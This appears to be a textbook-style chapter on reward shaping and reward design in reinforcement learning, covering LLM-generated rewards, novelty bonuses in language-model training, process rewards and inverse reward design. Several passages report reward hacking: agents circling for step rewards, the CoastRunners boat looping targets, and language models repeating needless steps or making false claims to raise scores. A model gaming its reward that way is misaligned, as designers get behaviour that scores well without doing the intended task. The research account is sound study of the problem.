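A language model can replace the gradient in the outer loop. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model wrote several reward functions as code. The system trained an agent on each, picked the one that led to the most success at the task, and gave the model statistics on how each part of the reward had changed during training. The model then rewrote the code, and the cycle repeated. The resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on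 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The search took a lot of computation, with hundreds of candidates in parallel simulations, and it provided little information about why the bad ones failed.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the failures of rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for nine small grid worlds, such as one where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Two kinds of fault were most common. In one, frequent small rewards outweighed the reward for finishing. For example, an agent that received 0.02 for every step forward walked in circles, like the simulated bicycle, and succeeded about 5% of the time. In the other, the code was wrong about the environment, for instance because it mixed up the numbers that stand for actions. More rarely, the added reward was too small to have any effect.

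They then let the model revise its code up to three times. Before each revision, they trained an agent for 500 episodes and applied simple rules to the results. For example, a mean shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning about reward hacking.

| Task | Objective reward only | First version of the code | After revisions | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
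| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

*Success rates over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.*

The added rewards helped most where the task had clear subgoals that random exploration rarely reached. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent could learn something from the objective reward alone, the generated rewards made the agent perform worse. Random network distillation succeeded less than 1% of the time on DoorKey 8×8 at all three weights that Wang and colleagues tried. On a smaller version of the task, it succeeded every time with a weight of 0.01 and about 15% of the time with 0.1.

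Further tests suggest that much of the improvement comes from good instructions, which a designer can provide at the start, and that diagnosing each failure matters less than the table implies. When the model received only the success rate and mean reward before each revision, the agents reached 68.6% on DoorKey 8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When it also received a general list of common mistakes, with no diagnosis of the run at hand, they reached 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining gap to the full method was too uncertain to count as a real difference. When the first attempt was given the same list and a complete description of the environment, revising showed no statistically clear benefit in any of six comparisons, which covered two tasks and three language models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5.

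### Potentials from pretrained models

Code of this kind has no particular form, so nothing prevents it from changing the best policy. A safer use of a pretrained model is to have it supply the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, do this for simulated robot arms. They show a vision-language model two images from the robot's experience, together with a sentence that describes the goal, and ask which image is closer to it. A small network r learns to score images so that the preferred one tends to score higher. The potential is

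$$\Phi(s)=0.9\,\sigma(r(s))$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and terminal states have a potential of 0. On the 20-press lock, a potential of 1.9 at the last position made the successful press earn −0.9. Here the potential stays below 0.9, so reaching a goal worth 1 always earns something positive. The network keeps learning during training, and after each change the system recalculates the shaped rewards of all stored steps. This avoids the mixture of old and new potentials that can spoil the guarantee in agents with replay buffers.

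The models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and their answers were poor. They judged 47.7% to 75.3% of pairs correctly, depending on the task, while always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. One model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. Shaping still sped up learning on all the tasks, at least slightly. In a task where the robot presses a button, shaping based on judgments that were 59.4% accurate beat a reward hand-written by experts. When the researchers instead added the learned scores directly to the objective reward, the agent learned worse policies in three of five tasks.

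The small gains on the hardest tasks may not come from the model's knowledge at all. In a separate test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy. Agents whose labels were all wrong learned more slowly at first but ended up ahead of agents with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential can make the agent explore more efficiently.

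Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, apply a similar idea to language models that act in text-based household and science tasks. For each task, they list milestones based on the instructions and one successful example. A second language model, which gets no further training, reads what the agent has done so far and picks the most advanced milestone the agent has reached. The potential rises from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. On average, the seven models tested correctly identified which of two situations was further along 92.5% of the time, and placed a situation at the right milestone 74.7% of the time.

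Training on these potentials produced higher success rates than GRPO, which samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those with above-average results. Success rates were 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher in all six combinations of model and environment. But the potentials themselves may account for only part of the gain, because the methods differ in other ways. The GRPO version gives every action in an attempt the same credit, while the other calculates credit for each step and also has access to a successful example for each task.

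Despite its name, this potential does not preserve the best policy. Zhao and colleagues deliberately discount future rewards by γρ, with ρ below 1, while the shaping formula uses γ. The potentials along the way therefore don't cancel, and an agent earns more by reaching milestones early and holding them. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. Setting ρ to 1 would not restore it, because failed attempts end with a potential above 0. Suppose there is no discounting, and one agent always reaches a milestone with a potential of 0.8 but never finishes the task. Its return is 0.8. Another agent finishes 30% of the time, earning a reward of 1 plus a potential of 1, and otherwise gets nothing. Its average return is only 0.6.

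| Method | Where the added reward comes from | Is the best policy sure to stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorg and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues | Gradient of the objective return | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Designer's hints, reweighted by the outer loop | No |
| Eureka, Wang and colleagues | Code from a language model | No |
| Müller and Kudenko | Potential learned from comparisons of images | Yes |
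| Hounwanou and colleagues | Language model's scores for each subgoal, used as a potential | Only while the subgoal stays the same |
| Zhao and colleagues | Milestones, used as a potential | No |

The methods in the first three rows instead measure the objective return in an outer loop, so they can drop a reward that lowers it. This safeguard depends on how accurate and frequent the measurements are, whereas a true potential is safe without them.

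### What the outer loop costs and requires

The search for a reward uses experience that could have gone into training. Wang and colleagues' revisions took up to 1,500 episodes in addition to the 3,000 of the main training. Extra training did not explain the gains on the grid worlds, but on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it helped more than revising the reward. Agents with the default reward scored 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. Agents with revised rewards scored 472 after 1,600 episodes, including 600 spent on the search.

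Calling a large model adds computation. Hounwanou and colleagues' shaping needs about two calls for every step the agent takes. This would have taken weeks on their computer, so they switched the shaping off in their only training run, and that run therefore can't show whether shaping helps. Müller and Kudenko avoid the problem by requesting only 20 comparisons at a time and using the small network to score everything else.

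An outer loop also selects rewards that suit the particular agent and stage of training on which it tests them. In Sorg and colleagues' proof, the reward that makes up for a false model depends on that model's predictions, so the same reward could mislead the agent if it later acquired a correct model. Short tests favour rewards that help early in training. On KeyCorridor, Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded 49% of the time when each test lasted 300 episodes and 100% when it lasted 800, though each setting had only three runs.

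All of this requires an objective return that the program can measure and that varies between attempts. In one of Wang and colleagues' hardest tasks, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and move a ball out of the way, every method stayed below 1%, so the outer loop had almost nothing to compare. Their warning about reward hacking was also meaningless for running robots, because their task has no point of success.

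A return that is easy to measure may leave out things the designer cares about. Sorg gives the example of a driverless car that is rewarded for arriving and penalized for crashing. The car may drive on the hard shoulder because its designer didn't think to forbid it. Sorg's framework assumes that the designer's objective is correct, so the time saved on the shoulder would be scored as an improvement in the outer loop.

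## Novelty bonuses and step rewards in training language models

For some tasks, a program can check a language model's work, for example by comparing its answer to a sum with the known answer or by running its code against tests. Researchers call a reward computed this way a verifiable reward. It gives an outer loop or a learner an objective return that is easy to measure, but it is sparse. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, only the final answer earns a reward, and one early mistake can ruin all the reasoning that follows.

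In training, the model writes a group of answers to each question and the program checks them. The algorithm then raises the probability of the answers that pass and lowers the probability of the rest. GRPO, the algorithm that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline, gives answer i the signal

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and sd is the standard deviation within the group. If one answer in four is correct, it gets a signal of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, every signal is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

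If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one about 0.8% of the time. Training therefore strengthens answers the model already produces occasionally. It can reach other answers only indirectly, when what the model learns on one question carries over to another.

### How training reduces variety

Carry-over can also do harm. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose training makes a model better at an easy problem and worse at a hard one:

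| | Easy problem, p | Hard problem, p | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 61% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but much worse with 256 attempts when a program can pick out the correct one.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found this pattern during training. They compared all the answers a model gave while being trained with the same number of answers from the untrained model. The model in training solved questions faster at first, but by the end it had solved fewer than the untrained model. It also gave fewer different answers to questions it had never got right. Those questions produce no reward signal, so the loss of variety must have spread from the questions the model had solved.

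### Counting final answers

A model almost never writes the same long text twice, so counting whole texts is useless. Final answers do repeat. Even with many samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. Song and colleagues therefore add a novelty bonus to GRPO's signal:

$$b(x,a)=\min\left(1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right)$$

Here N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to question x. They multiply the bonus by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model, and exclude the final answer from the update so that training reinforces only the reasoning before it. Otherwise the model could collect the bonus by attaching odd answers to the same reasoning.

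With this bonus, the models solved more of the training questions, but their test scores did not reliably improve. A bonus that shrinks as 1/√n suits random outcomes, such as a slot machine's payouts. An answer to a maths problem needs checking only once, yet a wrong answer still gets a bonus of 0.5 the fourth time it appears. Song and colleagues suspect that repeatedly returning to wrong answers hurt the models' performance on new questions.

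They therefore subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive bonus the first three times and a penalty from the fifth time on. On their easier training questions, they set the constant to 1, so the bonus is never positive and only discourages repetition. Another version ignores history and penalises an answer for each copy of it in the current group.

| Method | Llama, pass@1 | Llama, pass@32 | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@32 |
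|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.6 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| With count bonus | 20.8 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| With count bonus minus a constant | 24.2 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| With penalty for copies in the group | 22.7 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

*Test scores in per cent at the end of training on the harder question set, averaged over three runs.*

Part of the gain for Llama comes from avoiding plain GRPO's decline late in training. At its best point, plain GRPO had a pass@32 of 47.4%, higher than any of the final scores. When both methods are compared at their best points, the bonus minus a constant still had a higher pass@1 than plain GRPO (24.3% against 21.8%), but a lower pass@32.

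The bonuses made the largest difference to training on 996 questions that Llama had failed in all 512 attempts. However, training on those questions did not meaningfully improve test scores with any method.

Song and colleagues also analyse a simplified problem with K lines of reasoning that lead to only m different answers. Counting answers can reduce the total loss over T attempts to the order of √(mT log T), which does not depend on K. This requires that one line of reasoning teaches the learner which others lead to the same answer. Without such generalisation, the loss can be as large as K.

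### Novelty in the model's own representations

Two answers can reach the same result by different reasoning, and many tasks have no short final answer to count. *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts random network distillation, which measures novelty by the error in predicting a fixed random network's output. The method adds this novelty bonus after computing the signals from the correctness rewards.

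Whether the bonus is added before or after normalization matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four answers are all wrong and have bonuses of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. If the algorithm adds these to the rewards before normalizing, the last answer gets a signal of 1.73, the same as a single correct answer among four would get without bonuses. Adding the bonuses after normalizing keeps the difference between the last answer and the others at 0.02.

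Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, avoid training an extra network. A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. They average the last-layer hidden states over an answer to get a vector h and compress it to 512 numbers. For a group of k answers, the reward is

$$r_i+\beta\,h_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{k}h_jh_j^\top$$

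where β sets the size of the bonus, λ is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. The matrix Σ records how much of the group lies in each direction, so the bonus is high for an answer that points where few others do. Suppose λ is 1, three answers have the vector (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). Then Σ has 4 and 2 on its diagonal, and the bonuses are 1/4 for the three similar answers and 1/2 for the other. In this simple case, the formula is Kolter and Ng's 1/(1+n), with n counting similar answers in the group.

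The matrix resets with each batch, so the bonus doesn't fade during training. Like the penalty for copies, it encourages variety within a group, and a model could earn it by producing the same varied set of wrong answers every time.

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the measure without training, using it to pick varied answers from a large pool. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, this cut the number of answers that had to be checked before finding a correct one by about half on four sets of maths and coding tasks. The smallest model they tried, with half a billion parameters, gained nothing or did worse, probably because its hidden states represent the answers less well. Selection also failed to help at a high sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, because incoherent answers look novel too.

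They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version with the bonus. Plain GRPO lowered pass@k below the untrained model's at large k, while training with the bonus preserved or improved it. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, 80 answers from the model trained with the bonus were as likely to include a correct one as 256 from the model trained with plain GRPO.

This comparison slightly favours variety for its own sake, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and pass@k does not check the working. Random guessing would find the right answer about 23% of the time in 256 tries. Tuyls and colleagues also found that the untrained model assigned lower probability to the new answers than to its own, which they take as a sign of new behaviour. But unlikely text can also be incoherent, so the pass@k results are better evidence.

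### Rewarding a set of answers

All these methods add a bonus to a reward, so they need a weight that balances the two. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, multiply instead, and score a set of n answers together:

$$f=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i\right)\times\frac{\text{number of different approaches}}{n}$$

A second language model sorts the answers by their approach. For each question, the algorithm samples more than n answers, forms sets of n from them, and scores each set. An answer's signal is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

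Four correct answers that use the same approach score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. If one of them is wrong but tries a new approach, the set scores 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375, so training can make a failed attempt at a new approach more likely. This becomes harder as the model improves if the novelty bonus is added to the correctness reward instead of multiplied by it. With a bonus between 0 and 1 weighted by 0.5, no wrong answer can get a positive signal once more than half the answers are correct.

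Orney and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, but it can also reward variety at the expense of correctness. A model that always answers correctly with one approach averages 0.25 for sets of four. If it used a second approach a quarter of the time and got those answers wrong, its average would rise to about 0.30. The objective best suits questions with several approaches that work, because using all of them scores higher still. It gives no signal when every answer in the group is wrong, because every set then scores 0.

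In the Poly-EPO experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 53,000 maths problems. On pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, the untrained model overtook both GRPO and GRPO with an added diversity bonus from k = 32, while Poly-EPO improved more strongly as k grew. During training, the number of different approaches among correct answers rose steadily with Poly-EPO, stayed flat with GRPO plus the bonus, and began to fall after about 200 steps with GRPO alone. The same model counted these approaches and supplied the diversity score in training, so the count favours the methods trained on that score. The pass@k results do not depend on that model.

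### A student that never receives the bonus

A bonus can also harm abilities that the reward does not measure. A model in maths training could forget most of what it knows about history without losing any reward. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, therefore use separate models for exploring and for the task, as Şimşek and Barto had done with much simpler learners. The explorer trains on

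$$r_{\text{correct}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{novelty}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]+r_{\text{length}}$$

The reward for correctness is 1 or −1, and the length term is a penalty of up to 1 for answers that approach the length limit. The novelty term comes from random network distillation applied to the model's hidden states. The symbol **1**[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earns no novelty bonus. When the researchers gave the bonus to all answers, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward with what they call "novel garbage".

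Under this restriction, the bonus on the lock with 20 presses would be 0 until the lock first opened. The bonus encourages a model to find more ways to succeed, but it does not directly help with a problem the model has never solved.

The method has three stages:

1. One or more explorers train with the bonus, starting from the same model as the student.
2. A filter keeps answers that are correct, finish within a fixed length and contain no repetition loops. It then keeps only the shortest answer to each problem, up to 500 in total.
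3. The student learns to imitate these answers, then trains with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, without any novelty bonus.

The student can then serve as the starting point for another round. In the version with four rounds, λ falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

Each method used 300 reinforcement-learning updates, except one baseline that used 1,200. When the explorers and the student were separate models, 200 updates were used to train the explorers and 100 to train the student.

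| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 / pass@64 | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 / pass@64 | Ministral-3-3B, pass@1 / pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.42 / 73.82 | 61.06 / 79.86 | 27.95 / 56.50 |
| DAPO | 45.63 / 74.64 | 62.58 / 81.14 | 29.63 / 60.12 |
| DAPO with the bonus added directly | 45.08 / 74.43 | 62.20 / 80.82 | 29.21 / 59.22 |
| DAPO with four times the updates | 47.28 / 76.24 | 63.64 / 82.82 | 30.90 / 62.36 |
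| Separate models, one round | 48.93 / 77.83 | 64.69 / 84.50 | 32.16 / 64.59 |
| Separate models, several rounds | 51.81 / 83.04 | 66.50 / 87.63 | 34.76 / 72.56 |

*Average scores in per cent on five sets of maths problems.*

Adding the bonus directly lowered every score for all three models by less than one point compared with DAPO alone. Separating the models raised the scores by much more, and one round did better than DAPO with four times the updates. DAPO alone did not lower pass@64 here, so the loss of variety that Song and colleagues describe does not appear in every training run.

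The model trained with the direct bonus improved at maths, but it also did worse than before training on tests of knowledge, logic and following instructions. Punjwani and Goldblum call these drops "modest at our scale" and speculate that longer training would make them larger. The student avoided the drops, which may be partly because it was trained with a third of the reinforcement-learning updates and a fifth of the learning rate.

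Both filtering and further training seem to matter. On AIME 2024, DAPO scored 50.05%. A student that imitated unfiltered answers and then trained further scored 49.79%, and one that imitated filtered answers without further training scored 49.84%. A student that had both steps scored 52.76%. The explorers received the bonus in all these tests, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from novelty and how much from imitating short, correct answers. Replacing random network distillation with a version of Tuyls and colleagues' bonus lowered the average over the five sets from 48.93% to 48.06%, so the choice of bonus made a small difference.

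Stronger exploration helped the student only up to a point. With λ at 0.75, the explorer gave about 14 different final answers per AIME problem and the student about 10. With λ at 2, the explorer gave nearly 24, but the student gave fewer than 8, compared with 8.5 for DAPO alone.

### Searching agents without a bonus

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a novelty bonus on a model that answers questions by searching a small set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They trained the model with GRPO on 200 problems. In one version, an attempt earned an extra reward of 0.1 if it retrieved a combination of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved.

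With 64 attempts at each of 100 two-step questions, the untrained model solved 77, the model trained without the bonus solved 81, and the model trained with the bonus solved 78. So the bonus was not needed for the improvement. But a memory conflict on the shared computers ended the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 training steps. The model trained without the bonus also solved 78 after 850 steps, so the final difference could reflect its longer training.

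The improvement is also uncertain. Training without the bonus gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of the six changes would be gains about 11% of the time. Zhai and colleagues plausibly suggest that a bonus would add little here because the untrained model already tried about 40 different sequences of searches in its 64 attempts at each question.

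### Rewards for each step

GRPO credits every word in an answer equally, so it also reinforces any unnecessary steps in a correct answer. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of the reasoning, so that good and bad steps can get different credit. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on people's judgements of individual steps and used it to choose among finished answers.

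Training on such scores is riskier than using them to choose between outputs, because the model can learn to produce whatever scores well. Suppose each step that the second model accepts earns 0.1 and a correct final answer earns 1. A correct answer with five accepted steps earns 1.5, while a wrong answer with 20 accepted steps that only restate the question earns 2. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found this kind of reward hacking in practice, with models raising their reward by repeating correct but unnecessary steps.

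*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards when it trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek instead used rules that checked the final answer and the format. According to the report, process reward models are difficult to use because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, to judge whether a step is correct, and to prevent reward hacking once a learned model supplies the reward. Retraining the reward model would also have required more computation.

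In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose rewarding each step for the change it makes to the chance of success. Suppose that chance starts at 0.4. Restating the question leaves it at 0.4 and earns 0, however often the model does it. A useful idea then raises the chance to 0.7 and earns 0.3, a mistake lowers it to 0.2 and earns −0.5, and correcting the mistake leads to the right answer, which raises it to 1 and earns 0.8.

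A program can estimate the chance of success after each step by completing the answer many times from that point and counting the successes. For an answer with four steps and 16 completions per step, this takes 64 extra completions. A learned model can predict these chances with less computation, but its predictions can be wrong.

### Potentials over a whole answer

A reward for progress is potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential and no discounting. Whether it keeps the guarantee depends on what remains after adding up the rewards over the whole answer:

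$$r+\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(\text{question})$$

If the potential at the end of an answer is 0, the guarantee holds, but shaping then changes the total reward of every answer to a question by the same amount. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the training signals are exactly what they would have been without shaping. A potential that keeps the guarantee therefore has no effect if the algorithm uses only the total reward.

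If the final potential is the true chance of success, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, the four rewards add up to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Adding them to the correctness reward r gives 2r − 0.4. This doubles both the gap between correct and wrong answers and the spread of the rewards, so GRPO's signals again stay the same.

The guarantee fails if a learned score remains at the end. Suppose a judge gives a persuasive wrong answer 0.9 and a clumsy correct one 0.2, and the designer doubles the step rewards. Ignoring the starting potential, which is the same for both, the wrong answer earns 1.8, while the correct one earns 1.4, including a reward of 1 for being correct. Zhao and colleagues' milestones have this weakness.

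Mismatched discounting can also break the guarantee. Suppose the shaping formula uses a γ of 0.99, but the algorithm adds up the rewards without discounting. Each intermediate state then lowers the total by 1% of its potential. A correct answer that passes through 150 states with a potential of 0.8 loses 1.2, which takes its total from 1 to −0.2. A wrong answer that passes through ten such states loses only 0.08, so it ranks higher.

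A safe potential helps only if the algorithm gives credit step by step. If each step's credit includes all later rewards, the potential can reduce noise, as it can for other policy-gradient methods. An algorithm can reduce the noise further by crediting each step only with its own change in potential, but this works only if the potential is accurate for the current model. Suppose a false claim raises the estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, although the true chance falls to 0.1. The claim gets a credit of 0.5 every time. When the answer fails, the loss of 0.8 falls on the last step, so the model learns to make the claim.

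### Penalties for length

Length penalties have a similar problem. In Punjwani and Goldblum's experiments, answers could contain up to 32,768 tokens, and the penalty grew from 0 to 1 over the last 6,554. A correct answer at the limit therefore scored 0, which was still higher than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

That ordering does not guarantee that the most accurate policy scores highest, because a policy's score is an average over all its answers. Suppose a model is correct 60% of the time if it reasons up to the limit and 20% of the time if it answers early. Reasoning to the limit earns an average of 0.2 before the penalty and −0.8 after it. Answering early earns an average of −0.6, so training favours the less accurate policy.

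A designer could put the length penalty in potential form by lowering the potential as the answer gets longer and returning it to 0 at the end. The model would then get back at the end everything it had lost, so long answers would carry no net penalty and the same answers would remain best. If the designer wants shorter answers, the length penalty has to be part of the objective reward, at a rate that reflects how much accuracy the designer would give up for brevity.

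## Designing rewards that serve an objective outside the agent

A designer may give an agent a reward that differs from the objective reward, either on purpose or by mistake. The designer does this on purpose when the agent is too limited to do well with the objective reward, as Sorg and colleagues did for the bird that could not see its food. Mistakes can happen because the designer is also limited, since nobody can foresee every way of collecting a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) draws this contrast and addresses the case of the limited designer.

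Sorg and colleagues conjectured that unbounded agents need no reward separate from the designer's objective. If they are right, deliberately giving an agent a different reward becomes less useful as agents improve. Mistakes in the reward become more dangerous, however, because a more capable agent is better at finding what the designer overlooked.

### A payment that helps one planner and traps another

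A reward that a designer adds to help an agent can also be a mistake. Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel ten steps along a corridor to a door. Delivery earns 1 and ends the task, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the robot plans only one or two steps ahead. With the objective reward alone, it wanders at random until it happens to come near the door. The designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every step towards the door, and the robot walks straight there.

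The designer then upgrades the planner to look three steps ahead. When the robot is one step from the door, delivering at once earns 1.1. Stepping back, stepping forward and then delivering earns

$$0+0.99\times 0.1+0.99^2\times 1.1\approx 1.18$$

so the robot steps back. It returns to the square beside the door, plans again, and again prefers the detour. It never delivers the parcel.

| Look-ahead | Objective reward alone | With 0.1 per step towards the door |
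|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 steps | Wanders until near the door, then delivers | Goes straight to the door |
| 3 to 9 steps | Wanders until near the door, then delivers | Never delivers |
| 10 steps or more | Goes straight to the door | Never delivers |

The shaping reward works in every test with the weak planner it was meant for. The designer's mistake, letting the robot step back without a penalty, did not show up in those tests. A penalty of 0.1 for each step back would reduce the value of the detour to 1.08, and the robot would deliver at every look-ahead. Such mistakes can also show up with a weak agent. In Mountain Car, an ordinary learner discovered that it could get more reward for displacement by avoiding the goal.

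### The boat race

Some rewards go wrong even though nobody shaped them for a weak learner. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress. OpenAI had included the game in a racing benchmark, assuming the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

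The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting the same three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It did not finish the course, and it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

Clark and Amodei suggest that the agent could imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish the race, or learn from occasional human judgements of its play. It could also learn the usual goal of a race from many similar games. They point out that if most of those games penalise driving off the road only lightly, an agent trained this way may wrongly treat it as a minor mistake where the stakes are much higher.

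### How people write rewards

Designers usually find a reward by trial and error, watching the agent and changing the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that 92% of the 24 reinforcement learning experts they surveyed had designed their latest reward this way. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to published rewards for automated driving and found flaws in nearly all of them.

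Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward in one-hour sessions. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. The task was a version of Singh and colleagues' world of food and water, in which the agent can't eat while thirsty. The agent lives for 200 steps, and its objective return is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

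Every available algorithm could learn from the objective reward alone, yet 97% of the participants shaped the reward. The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward and measured its objective return. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the best possible return, but only 47% did so in every layout, including those with food and water in opposite corners.

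One participant gave the agent −1 when it was hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. Walking to the food earns 2.7, eating earns about 10 before the agent becomes thirsty (a 10% chance per step), and walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. The round trip therefore earns about 3.7 in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way out. Staying at the water and drinking earns 0.3 per step, and the best policy for this reward is to do that forever.

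The participant had ranked the four situations from worst to best and turned the ranking into numbers. Most participants (83%) reasoned this way, treating a reward as a judgment of each situation. Only 30% mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards over time.

A reward designed by trial and error can also suit only the learner it was tested on. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with Q-learning under different settings. One of them gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With this reward, the agent was free of hunger for about 94,000 of its 400,000 training steps when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but for only about 13,000 when γ was 0.99. Across all the rewards, the rankings under the two settings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. These scores measure learning during training, so they don't show that the best policy changed.

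Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That share probably overstates the problem, because a typical participant tried about four rewards, which gave roughly nine comparisons in which a discarded reward could do better, and a margin of 20,000 steps out of a million counted as clearly better. But some of the differences were large. With one version of DQN, a participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 and the submitted one scored 1,031.

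If researchers tune a reward on one algorithm and then use that reward to compare several, the first algorithm has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that an agent allow for its designer's mistakes. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test map has no lava, so she doesn't think of it. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive into lava.

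With inverse reward design, the robot instead treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, given the map she wrote it for:

1. The robot considers many possible objectives. Each is a list of weights w on the features φ(ξ) of a path ξ, such as the number of steps on grass, and values the path at wᵀφ(ξ).
2. It works out which paths an agent would take on the training map M̃ with Alice's reward, whose weights are w̃.
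3. For each possible objective, it calculates how good those paths would be. The better they are, the more likely it is that a designer with that objective would write Alice's reward.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each objective.
5. It plans cautiously wherever the remaining objectives disagree.

The formula for the third step is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

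Here π is the designer's model of how the agent will behave, and a higher β means a more reliable designer.

Suppose Alice can write either a reward that sends the robot along a dirt route or one that sends it over the grass. If her objective values the dirt route at 2 and the grass route at 0, and β is 1, she writes the dirt reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If the values are swapped, the probability is 12%. A robot that initially considers the two objectives equally likely and then receives the dirt reward would assign 88% probability to the objective that favours dirt.

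Alice's reward provides no evidence about the value of lava, because no path on the training map crosses it. Objectives that differ only in how they value lava make the reward equally likely, so their relative probabilities don't change.

The robot still has to act under this uncertainty. If lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximises the average may drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample likely objectives and have the robot plan for the worst of them, which keeps it away from lava.

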